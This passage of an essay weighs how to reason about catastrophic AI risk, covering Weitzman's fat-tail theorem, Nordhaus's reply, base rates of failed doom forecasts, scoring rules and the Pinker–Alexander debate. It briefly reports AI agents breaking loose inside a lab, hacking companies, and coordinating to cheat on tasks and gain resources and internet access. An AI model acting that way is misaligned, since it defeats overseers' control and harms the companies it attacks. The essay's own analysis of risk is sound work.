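The theorem starts from uncertainty about how widely something varies. On a bell curve with a known spread, a result five standard deviations above the average turns up about once in 3.5 million draws. Someone who has to estimate the spread from ten observations might be greatly underestimating it, and so should expect a result that extreme about once in 3,700 draws. Statisticians call this higher chance of extreme results a fat tail. More observations make the tail thinner, but no finite number makes it as thin as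 the bell curve's.

The second factor is how quickly harm grows as people become poorer. Economists usually assume that losing half of your income hurts more if you are already poor. On a standard scale, with risk aversion set at 2, each halving of consumption roughly doubles the harm. The total expected harm then depends on whether the probabilities shrink faster than the harm grows. In this invented example, each further halving is one-eighth as likely as the one before if the tail is steep, and two-thirds as likely if it is shallow.

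| Consumption left | Harm | Chance, steep tail | Chance × harm | Chance, shallow tail | Chance × harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 | 1% | 0.010 | 1% | 0.010 |
| 1/4 | 3 | 0.125% | 0.004 | 0.67% | 0.020 |
| 1/8 | 7 | 0.016% | 0.001 | 0.44% | 0.031 |
| 1/16 | 15 | 0.002% | 0.0003 | 0.30% | 0.044 |

The contributions soon become negligible with the steep tail, so the sum approaches a limit, but with the shallow tail each row adds more than the one before and the sum grows without limit.

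The tail in Weitzman's model is shallower still, because the probability falls only as a power of the number of halvings. With ten observations, going from the hundredth halving to the hundred-and-first makes the outcome only about a tenth less likely, while the harm doubles. However many observations there are, the harm eventually grows faster than the probability falls. Taken literally, the model implies that people should give up almost everything they have today to secure a little more consumption in the future.

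Weitzman didn't take the infinity literally, and he removed it by setting a floor under consumption, which he tied to the value that people put on avoiding death. If a life is worth 100 times a year's consumption, the floor is about 1% of today's level, and if it is worth 1,000 times, the floor is 0.1%. But the right value for a whole civilization could be far higher, and the result of the cost-benefit analysis grows without limit as that value rises. The result therefore depends on a number that nobody knows. Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to these basic ideas than to the technical details.

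The theorem holds only if the possible loss has no limit (or one too remote to matter in practice), the harm keeps growing steeply as consumption approaches zero, and nothing we know beforehand, such as a law of physics, rules out the most extreme values.

### Nordhaus's reply

Nordhaus, who had criticized Forrester's World2 model in 1973, thought these assumptions too strong. In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (Nordhaus, 2009) he concluded that the theorem doesn't apply to a wide range of uncertain situations. He developed the case in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus, 2010) with the example of an asteroid that we could deflect for $10 trillion. If zero consumption is infinitely bad, we should pay even when the chance of a collision is one in 10^1,000,000. Societies don't behave like that, and it is hard to see why they should.

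Nordhaus also thought that evidence could limit the tail. Weitzman had averaged the upper extremes of 22 studies of how much the planet warms when carbon dioxide doubles. Nordhaus showed that this exaggerates the uncertainty because it gives small studies as much weight as large ones. If one study has 10 observations and another has 10,000, averaging their extremes gives a margin of error about 18 times too wide. From 400,000 years of Antarctic ice, he derived an upper limit of about 12°C of warming per doubling, which is still alarming.

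He then measured how often economies collapse, using data on 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. Output per person fell by more than half in 1.1% of ten-year periods. The frequency of larger falls dropped quickly enough with their size to keep the expected loss finite, unless people are about twice as averse to risk as economists usually assume. He concluded that nobody had yet found a "loaded gun", meaning clear evidence of an infinite expected loss.

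The evidence on economic collapse is the weakest part of Nordhaus's reply. Most of the worst declines came from wars and commodity prices in single countries, which could still trade with and receive aid from the rest of the world. We can learn little from them about a disaster that strikes every country at once, and none of them could have been an extinction. Nordhaus ended by listing other events that deserve careful attention, including asteroids and "robotic enslavement".

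He was more persuasive about policy. The theorem concerns how bad things might be, but it includes no policy that would change them. If nothing can stop the worst asteroids, they should not affect how much we spend on asteroid defense.

The dispute matters less for AI than it may seem. Someone who gives AI a 10% chance of killing all 8.3 billion people doesn't need a theorem about fat tails to justify concern, because the expected loss is already 830 million lives. The theorem matters when the probability is tiny and the argument depends entirely on the size of the loss.

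### Are the probabilities too unreliable to use?

Narayanan and Kapoor object to the probabilities used in the calculation. They think estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction have so little basis that governments should not use them, though they don't object in principle to assigning probabilities to unique events.

They consider three ways to justify a probability. The first is to count similar cases, as car insurers do, but nothing similar enough to human extinction caused by AI has happened. The second is to derive it from a theory. That works for asteroids, because astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can use physics to estimate how often large ones occur. AI risk depends on inventions and political decisions for which no such theory exists. The third is personal judgment, and experts' judgments differ widely. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of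 the AI experts put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave a figure too close to zero to read on the chart of results. Participants argued for months and could earn money for persuading others, but few changed their minds.

A good track record doesn't help much either, they argue. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never gives a figure below 1%. Under one common scoring method, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first was better.

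That number is too pessimistic because it assumes that the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck on ordinary questions hides the small difference between them. If both answered the same thousand questions about events with a true probability below 1%, the cautious forecaster would expect ten of the events to happen, and only about five would. About a thousand such questions would usually be enough to tell the forecasters apart. The essay's second argument, that skill at one kind of question may not carry over to another, still holds. We would not believe an excellent election forecaster who announced that aliens would land within a year.

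Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a legitimate government owes people reasons for restricting what they may do, and that "a forecaster said 10%" isn't much of a reason. They therefore want policies that are useful even if the risk is negligible, and they reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the risk.

The obvious reply is that decisions need some estimate. A government that refuses a delay because of its cost has acted as if *p* × *r* × *L* were smaller than that cost, even if nobody calculated it. In a comment below the essay, a reader pointed out that it also makes a confident claim about risk, namely that restrictions would increase it. The same reader asked why policies should have to work if the risk is negligible, but not if it is high. The essay's answer is that the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to restrict freedom. That is a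 reasonable principle of government, but it only determines who has to make the argument, not how dangerous AI is.

Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, takes the opposite view of what to do under ignorance. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (Irving, 2026), he puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%, and he wants a pause now. He says he isn't claiming precision, only that several basic questions are unresolved and will probably stay that way until it is too late. He is right that ignorance doesn't imply safety, but it doesn't imply 50% either. Someone with no information could divide the future into three outcomes (extinction, lasting loss of control, and neither) and give each a one-in-three chance. The estimate has to come from arguments about what AI systems will be able and inclined to do.

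Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, suggests that experts state their ignorance separately from their estimates. Imagine a six-sided die on which you have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. At least one side has a star and at most four do, and the best guess from what you have seen is one in three. Similarly, an expert who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% might have strong evidence for and against it, while another who gives the same number might have almost no evidence and a slight leaning. Lohn would have experts split their confidence into three parts, for catastrophe, against it, and unknown. The first expert would then answer (0.25, 0.75, 0) and the second (0.001, 0.003, 0.996).

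This is an improvement for a reader who wants to know whether more research would help, but it doesn't settle what to do in the meantime. A government told "0.001 for, 0.003 against, the rest unknown" still has to decide how to treat the unknown part, and any choice about a costly policy will imply some probability.

The spread between possible answers also matters. Bates estimated the risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI at 1.6% in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, but warned that a single average is misleading when the inputs are uncertain by factors of hundreds. Suppose a reader is 90% sure that the risk is 0.1% and thinks there is a 10% chance that it is 20%. Her overall probability is 2.1%, and nearly all of it comes from the view she thinks is probably wrong. If she must decide today, 2.1% is the right figure to use. If she can wait a year and find out which view is correct, the research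 may be worth more than either policy.

Narayanan and Kapoor's latest position depends less on any such number. Most of the resilience measures that Kapoor and colleagues now want at the center of AI policy would be worth having even if AI posed no threat, so they pass the 2024 test. The group also plans to regularly repeat its trials of AI agents on open-ended research, partly to get early warnings. Those trials could supply some of the evidence that the earlier essay found missing.

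We can judge policies of this kind without settling the disagreement over probabilities, but the case for a long pause depends on it, because the break-even figures for the two-year delay lie between 0.14% and 1.4%, well within the range where the experts disagree. Evidence that moves the estimates clearly above or below those break-even figures would bring the two sides closer.

### When a tiny probability takes over

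If we also count the people whom extinction would prevent from being born, *L* can be arbitrarily large. Suppose the future could contain 10^16 people. A policy that lowers the risk of extinction by one in a billion then saves ten million expected lives, more than most governments will ever save by ordinary means. By this reasoning, anyone who can describe a way humanity might go extinct could justify almost unlimited spending to prevent it. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal punishment is reason enough to believe in God.

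The comparison to Pascal's wager is a good objection when the estimated probability is one in a billion, but a bad one when it is 1%. People insure their houses against fires that have well under a 1% chance of happening in a given year, and nobody calls that a Pascal's wager. At one in a billion, we usually can't tell whether a policy lowers the risk or raises it. A rule meant to prevent an AI takeover might make one slightly more likely by driving research into secrecy. Guesses this small about the benefit and the harm can cancel out, and multiplying them by 10^16 doesn't make them more reliable.

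Nordhaus has a practical test for whether a decision depends on the tail. A city deciding how close to a fault line people may build can first plan for earthquakes with at least a 1% chance each year, then for those with at least a 0.1% chance, then 0.01%. If the safe distance hardly changes, the city can ignore the rarest earthquakes. If it grows from 100 meters to 200, 400 and then 1,000, the decision depends on events the city knows almost nothing about.

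The same test works on AI policy. If an expensive restriction is worthwhile at both a 5% and a 1% chance of catastrophe, the case for it doesn't depend on tiny probabilities. But if its supporters can justify it only by including future generations and a one-in-a-billion chance, they should look for better evidence before asking anyone to pay for it.

### Reporting a claim in three parts

A report of a long-horizon claim should give the central forecast, the tail probability and the size of the loss separately. The central forecast is what the forecaster thinks is most likely to happen. The tail probability needs a date and, if the forecaster expects the risk to rise, its pattern over time. The account of the loss should include whether people could recover from it. The figures in the next table are invented, except for the population and Ehrlich's 200 million deaths.

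| Claim | Central forecast | Tail probability | Size of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ehrlich in 1968, more carefully | Hunger continues at about its present level | 10% by 1980 | 200 million deaths; the survivors recover |
| Simon in 1980, more carefully | Metals get cheaper | 2% by 2030 that shortages halve world output | Decades of poverty; recovery likely |
| An AI pessimist in 2026 | AI makes most people richer | 10% by 2036, most of it after 2031 | 8.3 billion deaths; no recovery |
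| An AI skeptic in 2026 | The same, but more slowly | 0.1% by 2036 | The same |

The pessimist and the skeptic in the last two rows expect nearly the same future, but their tail probabilities differ by a factor of 100. Ten years of growing prosperity would provide almost no evidence about which of them is right.

The last column needs a description in words as well as a number. Harford retells a story about planners at a mainframe computer company who carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power. They never thought seriously about whether that power would come from mainframes or from laptops and game consoles, so even a perfect forecast would not have helped them. A probability of "doom" has the same defect, because it doesn't distinguish a virus that kills everyone from a takeover that leaves people alive, and the two call for different defenses.

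## Deciding what past failed predictions show

Many people dismiss warnings about AI because earlier forecasts of doom failed. Pessimists Archive's *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?* (2023) makes this argument by comparing Ehrlich with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and expects smarter-than-human AI to kill everyone. It quotes Stewart Brand, a former supporter of Ehrlich, who asks "How many years do you have to not have the world end" before you conclude that the reason for expecting it to end was wrong.

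The argument from failed predictions is stronger when it starts from the reasons the resource forecasts failed, rather than just the fact that they did. Respected scientists extended a growth curve, underestimated how people would adapt, and were far more confident than their evidence allowed. People who warn of AI catastrophe also extend a growth curve, in what AI systems can do, and assume that safety research and institutions will respond too slowly. By this reasoning, their warnings are probably wrong too, even if nobody can yet identify the mistake. Similarly, a reader in 1968 would have been right to doubt Ehrlich even if she had never heard of short-stemmed wheat and so couldn't refute him.

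The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker also argues that the case for catastrophe needs too many steps. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quotes his complaint that people who fear AI keep adding "one dubious assumption after another". If a catastrophe takes five steps, and each has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all five is 33%. At 50% a step, it is 3%. But that covers only one route to disaster. With three independent routes at 3% each, the chance that at least one leads to catastrophe is about 9%.

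### Ehrlich and Yudkowsky

Ehrlich and Yudkowsky made different kinds of claim, though their warnings sound alike. Ehrlich's warning that "the end will come" had a deadline of 1985 and no conditions. Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* in 2023 that everyone's death is the most likely result of building a superhumanly smart AI. Nobody has yet built the kind of AI he means, so his forecast hasn't been tested. Pessimists Archive also quotes him giving children conceived in 2022 "a fair chance" of living to see kindergarten. Most of them will start in 2028, but "a fair chance" is so vague that their survival would barely count against him.

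The article calls both men fatalists who think people can only wait for death. It also objects that Yudkowsky wants governments to track advanced chips and destroy rogue data centers by airstrike, but these proposals contradict the charge of fatalism. The objection to his policies is more serious, given what happened in India.

The article made forecasts too. It said that history would prove Yudkowsky as wrong as Ehrlich, and it doubted that superhuman AI was "anywhere close to being built". It argued that computers mastered chess because chess is a bounded game that they can play against themselves millions of times. A commenter replied that this explains why computers mastered chess first, but not why messier tasks would remain beyond them. The commenter's view has held up better. AI agents learned in 2025 to do software tasks that take programmers hours, as Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien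 recount in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (2026).

The article is right to ask Yudkowsky for a date by which he would admit error. Valentine (2025), who writes on LessWrong, a forum where many people worry about AI, has proposed a date for the whole community. *Consider chilling out in 2028* suggests that people seriously reconsider their focus on doom if 2028 arrives and the situation feels basically as it did in June 2025. The post compares talk about AI to a Shepard tone, a looping sound that seems to rise forever.

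Valentine admits to having no precise definition of "basically", but the situation has already changed a good deal. According to Yudkowsky and colleagues, AI agents broke loose inside OpenAI in May 2026 and were hacking other companies by July. If people who fear AI decide in 2028 not to reconsider, they can cite events like these and not only a feeling.

### Alexander's reply of 2024

On his blog Astral Codex Ten, Alexander responded to the argument that people once feared coffee, coffee proved safe, and so AI will be safe too. He compared this to arguing that because somebody once wrongly denied that halibut are fish, AI must be a fish. One failed warning shows only that warnings sometimes fail, which people already knew.

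His best point is that someone who looks for a false alarm will find one whether false alarms are common or rare. The example therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 1. A random sample would be much more informative. Suppose a reader can't decide whether 80% or 40% of warnings are false. One randomly chosen false alarm favors the higher figure by 2 to 1. If eight of ten randomly chosen warnings are false, the sample favors it by 2⁸ × (1/3)², or about 28 to 1.

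Alexander also wants to count the dangers that people ignored. People worried too little about tobacco, leaded gasoline, global warming and the painkiller OxyContin until each had done great harm. He also names AIDS and the Second World War as cases where forecasts of mass death came true. Covid belongs with them, because in September 2019 a board convened by the World Health Organization and the World Bank warned that the world was unprepared for a fast-moving respiratory pandemic.

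He then found the same flaw in an argument he had liked. The computer scientist Stuart Russell tells how Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of atomic power less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The story shows that experts can wrongly call something impossible, but not how often they do.

*Why Can't Steven Pinker and AI Safety Altruists Get Along?* (2018) had already argued that a history of mistaken predictions can't justify dismissing every such worry. That is true, and it answers the argument from coffee, but not the stronger argument, because the resource forecasts failed repeatedly and for related reasons. Although coffee has almost nothing in common with AI, Ehrlich's reasoning might resemble the reasoning behind predictions of AI catastrophe.

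### Pinker and Alexander in 2026

In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, published in September, Pinker (2026) turned down Alexander's debate challenge and listed four arguments against fears of AI doom. Alexander answered them in October, and Pinker published a much longer reply in November. In *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, Robbins (2026) then scored the contest in the novelist's voice, giving Pinker two and a half points and Alexander one.

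Pinker and Alexander first disagree about what intelligence is. Pinker says that people who fear AI treat intelligence as a quantity of power, rising from animals through dull and clever people to an all-knowing machine. He thinks that any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replies that he needs only the commonsense claim that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, that its successors will be more intelligent still, and that at some point they will surpass people.

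Alexander argues that intelligence is one general thing, citing studies of people, rats and primates in which individuals or species that do well on one mental task tend to do well on others. He sees the same pattern in AI, where the models that translate best also write the best sonnets and political forecasts. The AI evidence is weaker than it looks, because newer models have had more training of nearly every kind, so their skills would rise together even if they were unrelated. Alexander notes that companies often made no special effort to train the extra skills, which helps his case. Comparing models trained with the same computing power would be a better test.

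Pinker is still right that even a brilliant AI can't deduce the result of a drug trial without running it, so some kinds of progress will be slower than its thinking. Alexander accepts that improvement will level off eventually, but sees no compelling reason for it to do so just below human level. He seems right, and an AI could be dangerous without being all-knowing.

They also disagree about motives. According to Robbins, Alexander believes that a machine can acquire goals its builders never intended. Pinker's interview with Shermer (2026), *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up*, discusses whether greater intelligence brings a desire for power. Yudkowsky and colleagues report that in summer 2026, groups of AI agents coordinated to cheat on tasks and to get resources and internet access. Resources help with almost any task, so an AI may seek them without having an animal's ambition. That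 counts against Pinker if he thinks only evolved creatures would seek power. But cheating on a task is far less extreme than trying to eliminate humanity.

Pinker is reassured that AI depends on people for chips and electricity. Alexander expects people to voluntarily give AI control of that supply. The dependence protects people while it lasts, but the AI in the "race" ending of *AI 2027* waits until it no longer needs them. Pinker says he likes bets, as Alexander does, provided the predictions are verifiable. They could bet on whether a chip factory will run for a month without human workers by 2032.

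Pinker dismisses Alexander's estimates of the probability of extinction as "moods with decimal points". In his November essay, he adds that they make extinction more likely than Marco Rubio winning the 2028 Republican nomination. The joke works because everyone will know the nominee in two years, while there will never be a comparable way to check Alexander's estimates. But Pinker also calls most of the doom scenarios "preposterous", starting with the AI that turns our bodies into paperclips. This implies that each has a low probability, which Pinker can't check any better than Alexander can check his own estimates.

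Robbins points out that Pinker and Alexander agree on more than their tone suggests. Both think AI is dangerous and needs regulation, and neither wants to ban it now. Pinker's safeguards include liability for harm, while Alexander wants limits on computing power. They also argue about whether AI systems can suffer, which has no bearing on whether AI will kill anyone.

### Skeptics who underestimated AI

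Alexander's sharpest reply to Pinker is a list of Pinker's own forecasts. Alexander says that at each stage since GPT-2 in 2019, Pinker has thought AI was unlikely to get much more intelligent. In 2022 they discussed GPT-3's failure to say how many trophies are on a table if you put down two and then add one. Alexander expected larger models to solve such problems, and Pinker guessed that they wouldn't. GPT-4 solved them a year later. In 2023 Pinker noted that AI couldn't work out that a person alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and said, "I doubt it will improve exponentially". By October 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model had solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow.

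The 2022 guess was clearly wrong. The 2023 remark is harder to score, because "exponentially" means little without a measure and "doubt" is not a probability. Other experts shared Pinker's skepticism. In *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2022), who took part in the 2022 discussion, recalls that Pinker, Ernest Davis, Gary Marcus and Douglas Hofstadter were more impressed by GPT-3's blunders than by its abilities. Hofstadter said in 2023 that AI's progress had overturned his beliefs and frightened him. LeCun said in 2022 that even a "GPT-5000" trained only on text would never learn that pushing a table moves the things on it, but GPT-4 could answer such questions the next year.

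People with no stake in the argument made the same mistake. In 2021 the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt paid for a contest to forecast AI scores on a test of competition mathematics. The forecasters expected the best score in June 2022 to be about 13%, but it was 50%.

AI's enthusiasts have made the opposite mistake, expecting progress sooner than it came. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, wrote in 1965 that machines would be able to do any work a person can do within twenty years. Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten, but hospitals are still hiring radiologists.

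The skeptics' failed predictions count against any argument that AI is safe because it will stay weak. They hardly affect the argument of Kapoor and colleagues, who expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. They also don't show that a very capable AI would want to harm people. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) forecasts that extinction won't happen by 2030. He will very probably be right, but someone who put the risk at 5% would also expect no extinction by then.

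### Choosing a reference class

Warnings of AI catastrophe can be compared with several groups of past warnings, called reference classes. The share of warnings that came true, called the base rate, differs greatly between these groups.

| Reference class | How people choose the cases | Base rate | Main distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions of human extinction | Lists of failed prophecies, many of them religious | None that means anything | Nobody would survive to record a success |
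| Predictions of mass death | From memory | No agreed figure | People remember dramatic hits and misses |
| Expert warnings about technologies and other hazards | Official case studies, or lists of alleged false alarms | 4 of 88 alleged false alarms were genuine, in one disputed study | Each list starts from cases that suit one side |
| Resource-exhaustion forecasts | Famous books and bets | 1 to 3 right out of 9 well-known forecasts | Bold forecasts become famous, and cautious ones don't |

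Every prediction of human extinction whose date has passed has failed, and this would be true however dangerous the world had been, because no one would be left to record a correct one. Adding religious prophecies to the list of failures does not make it more informative, because a prophet's error is weak evidence about whether an engineer's argument is sound.

Forecasts of mass death include the pandemic warning of 2019 as well as Ehrlich's famines. To calculate how often such forecasts come true, someone would have to collect them all before knowing the outcomes and decide how to count those that name no year. "There will be another pandemic" is almost bound to come true eventually, so its success would be little evidence of the forecaster's skill.

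Warnings about hazards have the best documentation. The European Environment Agency published 14 case studies in 2001. The first question in each was when scientists had first given a credible warning, according to the agency's *Twelve late lessons*. That question suits cases where the harm is already known. The agency says a second report added cases such as lead in gasoline, mercury and tobacco smoke. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* that in most of the two reports' cases, governments ignored a sound warning. According to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*, the agency had looked for false alarms to include in 2001 and found none that were strong enough. The warnings in these reports look accurate largely because of how the agency picked them.

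Hansen and colleagues also searched the literature for cases that critics had called false alarms, and found 88. Irish Environment reports that they judged only four to be genuine false alarms: swine flu in the United States, saccharin, food irradiation and the corn disease Southern leaf blight. In about 30 others, the evidence showed a real risk.

In four of the study's 88 cases, or 4.5%, governments had regulated something harmless. That isn't the share of all warnings that prove false, because false warnings that governments ignored didn't count. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, liked the idea of the study but objected that its criteria labeled many highly uncertain risks as "real". If we count only the four false alarms and the 30 or so real risks, 12% were false. If the other 54 cases were all false too, the figure would be 66%.

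Of nine well-known resource forecasts with a date or a clear limit, only Hubbert's on American oil was right, and only until shale. Jevons on coal and Campbell and Laherrère on oil were partly right. The other six failed: Crookes on wheat, Hubbert on world oil, Ehrlich on famines and on metals, *Global 2000* on food prices, and Simmons on Saudi oil. The success rate is therefore 11%, or 33% if the partly right forecasts count. Some warnings that came true are missing from these nine because people don't classify them as resource forecasts. The collapse of Canada's cod fishery, for example, appears among the European agency's hazards.

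None of these rates can simply replace a forecaster's probability. Most of the nine resource forecasts were flat statements that something would happen, but Hubinger gives extinction a chance of more than 10%. If his estimate is near the bottom of that range, he thinks there is about a 90% chance that it won't happen. A base rate of 11% would be a serious problem for Yudkowsky's near-certainty, but it wouldn't contradict Hubinger's estimate.

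### Which causes of failure apply to AI

A resemblance between two forecasts matters only if the thing they share caused the failure.

| Cause of the resource failures | Does it apply to AI warnings? |
|---|---|
| Extending a growth curve | Partly. The dates may slip, but people who bet against the curve have mostly lost so far |
| Neglecting adaptation | Partly. Safety research can be fast where good tests exist |
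| Ignoring prices | No. No price rises as people lose control of AI |
| Treating a stock as fixed | Hardly. Skeptics who expect chips or data to run short are more exposed |
| Forecasting outside one's field | Not for capabilities, but yes for how society will respond |
| Claiming certainty | For Yudkowsky, yes. For people who say 10%, no |
| Moving the deadline | Yes, unless the forecaster fixes a date in advance |

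Failed forecasts of metal shortages are less reassuring about AI than they seem, because prices corrected those shortages but won't correct a loss of control over AI. Failed forecasts of famine are more relevant, because foundations and governments could fund AI safety research as they funded the high-yield wheat that helped avert it.

Ehrlich was an expert on butterflies who made forecasts about farming, whereas Hinton and Hubinger work on the technology they warn about. Alexander reports that 72% of the 1,580 researchers in Grace's latest survey want AI safety research to get more priority. Ball objects that the news coverage hardly questioned the warnings, because people assumed that whoever makes a technology knows it best. He has a point about part of the forecast, because building AI models gives researchers good evidence of what the models can do but much less about how governments,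 hospitals and armies will react. The resource pessimists were also worst at predicting how people would react.

### How much to adjust

Past failed predictions should mainly change how much weight a reader gives to experts' worry. Suppose the technical arguments alone persuade a reader that the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2036 is 2%, or odds of 1 to 49. She then hears that many AI researchers are warning of one, which she thinks would be 90% likely if the danger were real and 18% likely if it were not. The likelihood ratio is 90/18 = 5, so her odds rise to 5 to 49, or about 9%.

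Next she reads about Ehrlich, Crookes and Simmons. She decides that experts raise false alarms twice as often as she had thought, so she raises the 18% to 36%. This halves the ratio to 2.5 and therefore halves her odds, which lowers her probability to about 5%.

Suppose she goes further and concludes that experts would be just as likely to warn if there were no danger. The ratio is then 1, and her estimate returns to 2%, because such warnings are not evidence for or against danger. To cut her 9% odds tenfold, she would need a ratio of 0.5, which is impossible because experts would have to warn 180% of the time when there is no danger. She could fairly go below 2% only if the record revealed a flaw in the technical arguments themselves, such as a mistake about adaptation, and she should then correct that step instead of discounting all predictions of catastrophe.

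The numbers are invented, but halving the odds seems a reasonable upper limit for most readers. Sound warnings share many features with the failed ones. The ozone scientists also extended a growth curve, and Hubbert's American forecast also left out an important invention. The resource failures aren't independent, since two of the six are Ehrlich's. A reader who discounted expert warnings before choosing her numbers should make no further adjustment.

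Halving the odds lowers a 25% estimate to 14%, a 10% estimate to 5%, and a 1% estimate to 0.5%. In the earlier example, a two-year delay broke even at a risk of 0.14% or 1.4%, depending on how many deaths AI would otherwise prevent. None of the three estimates crosses either threshold, so readers who held them wouldn't change their minds about the delay because of the record.

Reassuring predictions should be judged the same way. Suppose the reader's 2% already included a factor of 1/2 because skeptics had told her that AI would stay too weak to be dangerous. The skeptics' failed predictions since 2019 might persuade her to weaken that factor to 2/3, which would raise her odds by a third and her 5% to about 6%.

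## Scoring forecasts and updating on evidence

After Ehrlich lost his bet on metal prices in 1990, he said the result didn't mean anything. A few months later the climatologist Hugh Ellsaesser lost $100 to James Hansen over the warmest year on record and said, "It doesn't change my opinion of what's going on." Meadows, who quoted both men, concluded that the bets had not changed any minds. John Hampden, a flat-Earth believer, behaved worse after losing £500 to the naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace in 1870. Wallace had shown that the surface of a long, straight canal curves, and the referee agreed, but Hampden never accepted the result and sent Wallace threats.

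Ellsaesser should have changed his opinion a little. If the $100 bet was at even odds, he must have thought Hansen would probably lose, while Hansen expected to win. A record year was therefore more probable on Hansen's view than on Ellsaesser's. If those probabilities were 80% and 20%, the likelihood ratio is 4, and someone who had given Hansen's view of global warming a 2% chance should have raised that to about 8%. Ellsaesser could have remained a skeptic, but his opinion could have stayed exactly the same only if he had expected the record as confidently as Hansen did, and then he would have had no reason to take the bet.

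### Saying in advance what would change your mind

Each side should write down, before the result is known, what would change its mind and by how much. The numbers have to fit together. A forecaster's probability today must equal the average of the probabilities she would hold after each possible result, weighted by how likely she thinks each result is:

p = q × p₁ + (1 − q) × p₀

Here *q* is the chance that an event happens, p₁ is her probability of catastrophe if it does, and p₀ is her probability if it doesn't. If the average were higher than *p*, she would expect to raise her estimate later, and should raise it now.

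An AI pessimist might put the chance of catastrophe at 20% and say she would raise it to 30% after an event she considers 40% likely. To be consistent, she must then lower it to about 13% if the event doesn't happen. People rarely state the lower number. If Ehrlich had tried to write down his own in 1980, he might have noticed that he considered metal prices a poor measure of scarcity and asked for a different bet.

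### The Brier and logarithmic scores

A scoring rule grades a probability once the outcome is known. The two most common rules are the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, and the logarithmic score:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Logarithmic score = −ln(probability given to what happened)

The Brier score is (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The logarithmic score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened. Lower is better on both. Ehrlich's 50% forecast of the end of England gets a Brier score of 0.25 and a logarithmic score of 0.69. His famine forecast, read as 99%, gets 0.98 and 4.6. The two scores differ most when a forecast is nearly certain and wrong. If Ehrlich had put famine at 99.99%, his Brier score would hardly have changed, but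 his logarithmic score would have doubled to 9.2.

Under both rules, a forecaster gets her best expected score by reporting the probability she believes. If she believes the chance is *q* but reports *p*, her expected Brier score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest when p = q.

Neither rule works for extinction. The table compares forecasts of 10% and 0.1%.

| Score | Forecast of 10% | Forecast of 0.1% |
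|---|---|---|
| Brier, if people survive | 0.01 | 0.000001 |
| Logarithmic, if people survive | 0.105 | 0.001 |
| Brier, if they don't | 0.81 | 0.998 |
| Logarithmic, if they don't | 2.3 | 6.9 |

Nobody would be alive to record the last two rows. The lower forecast therefore scores better whenever anyone can check, however high the real risk was. A forecast of zero would score better than both, so a forecaster who cares only about her score should say that extinction is impossible.

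The logarithmic score is also directly connected to Bayes' rule. The scores 0.105 and 0.001 differ by 0.104, which is the natural logarithm of 1.11. That number, 0.999/0.9, is the likelihood ratio by which survival favors the lower forecast. The same relationship holds for any two forecasters and any question, so a reader who keeps logarithmic scores for two camps is already tracking how much the evidence favors one over the other.

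### A bet with the money up front

Bets on extinction have the same problem, because a pessimist who wins can't collect. Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky avoided this in 2017 by having Caplan pay first, so that Yudkowsky could use the money before the extinction he expects. Caplan gave him $100 immediately, and Yudkowsky owes Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hasn't wiped out humanity by January 1, 2030.

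The terms look like even odds, but they also amount to a thirteen-year loan. If Yudkowsky could otherwise borrow at a real interest rate *r*, he breaks even when:

100 × (1 + r)^13 = 200 × (1 − p)

With no interest, Yudkowsky expects to gain from the bet if he thinks the chance of extinction is above 50%. At 2% interest the threshold falls to 35%, and at about 5.5% it falls to zero. Someone with expensive credit-card debt would therefore expect to gain by taking Yudkowsky's side even if they thought AI was perfectly safe, so accepting the bet is weaker evidence of a person's beliefs than it seems.

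Caplan also has to trust Yudkowsky to set aside $200 for a date he doesn't expect to reach. That trust would be much harder to give for $200,000, so such bets stay too small to show how confident anyone is. The bet settles who pays whom, but it gives us no evidence before 2030, and if Yudkowsky pays then, the payment will show only that people are still alive.

### How accurate are long-range forecasts?

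Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, collected the best-known evidence on expert forecasting. Over about twenty years he gathered some 28,000 forecasts on politics and economics from 284 experts. He reported in 2005 that the experts did only slightly better than chance and worse than simple rules that extended recent trends. The superforecasters whom Tetlock later helped identify did much better, but their record covers questions that resolve within about two years.

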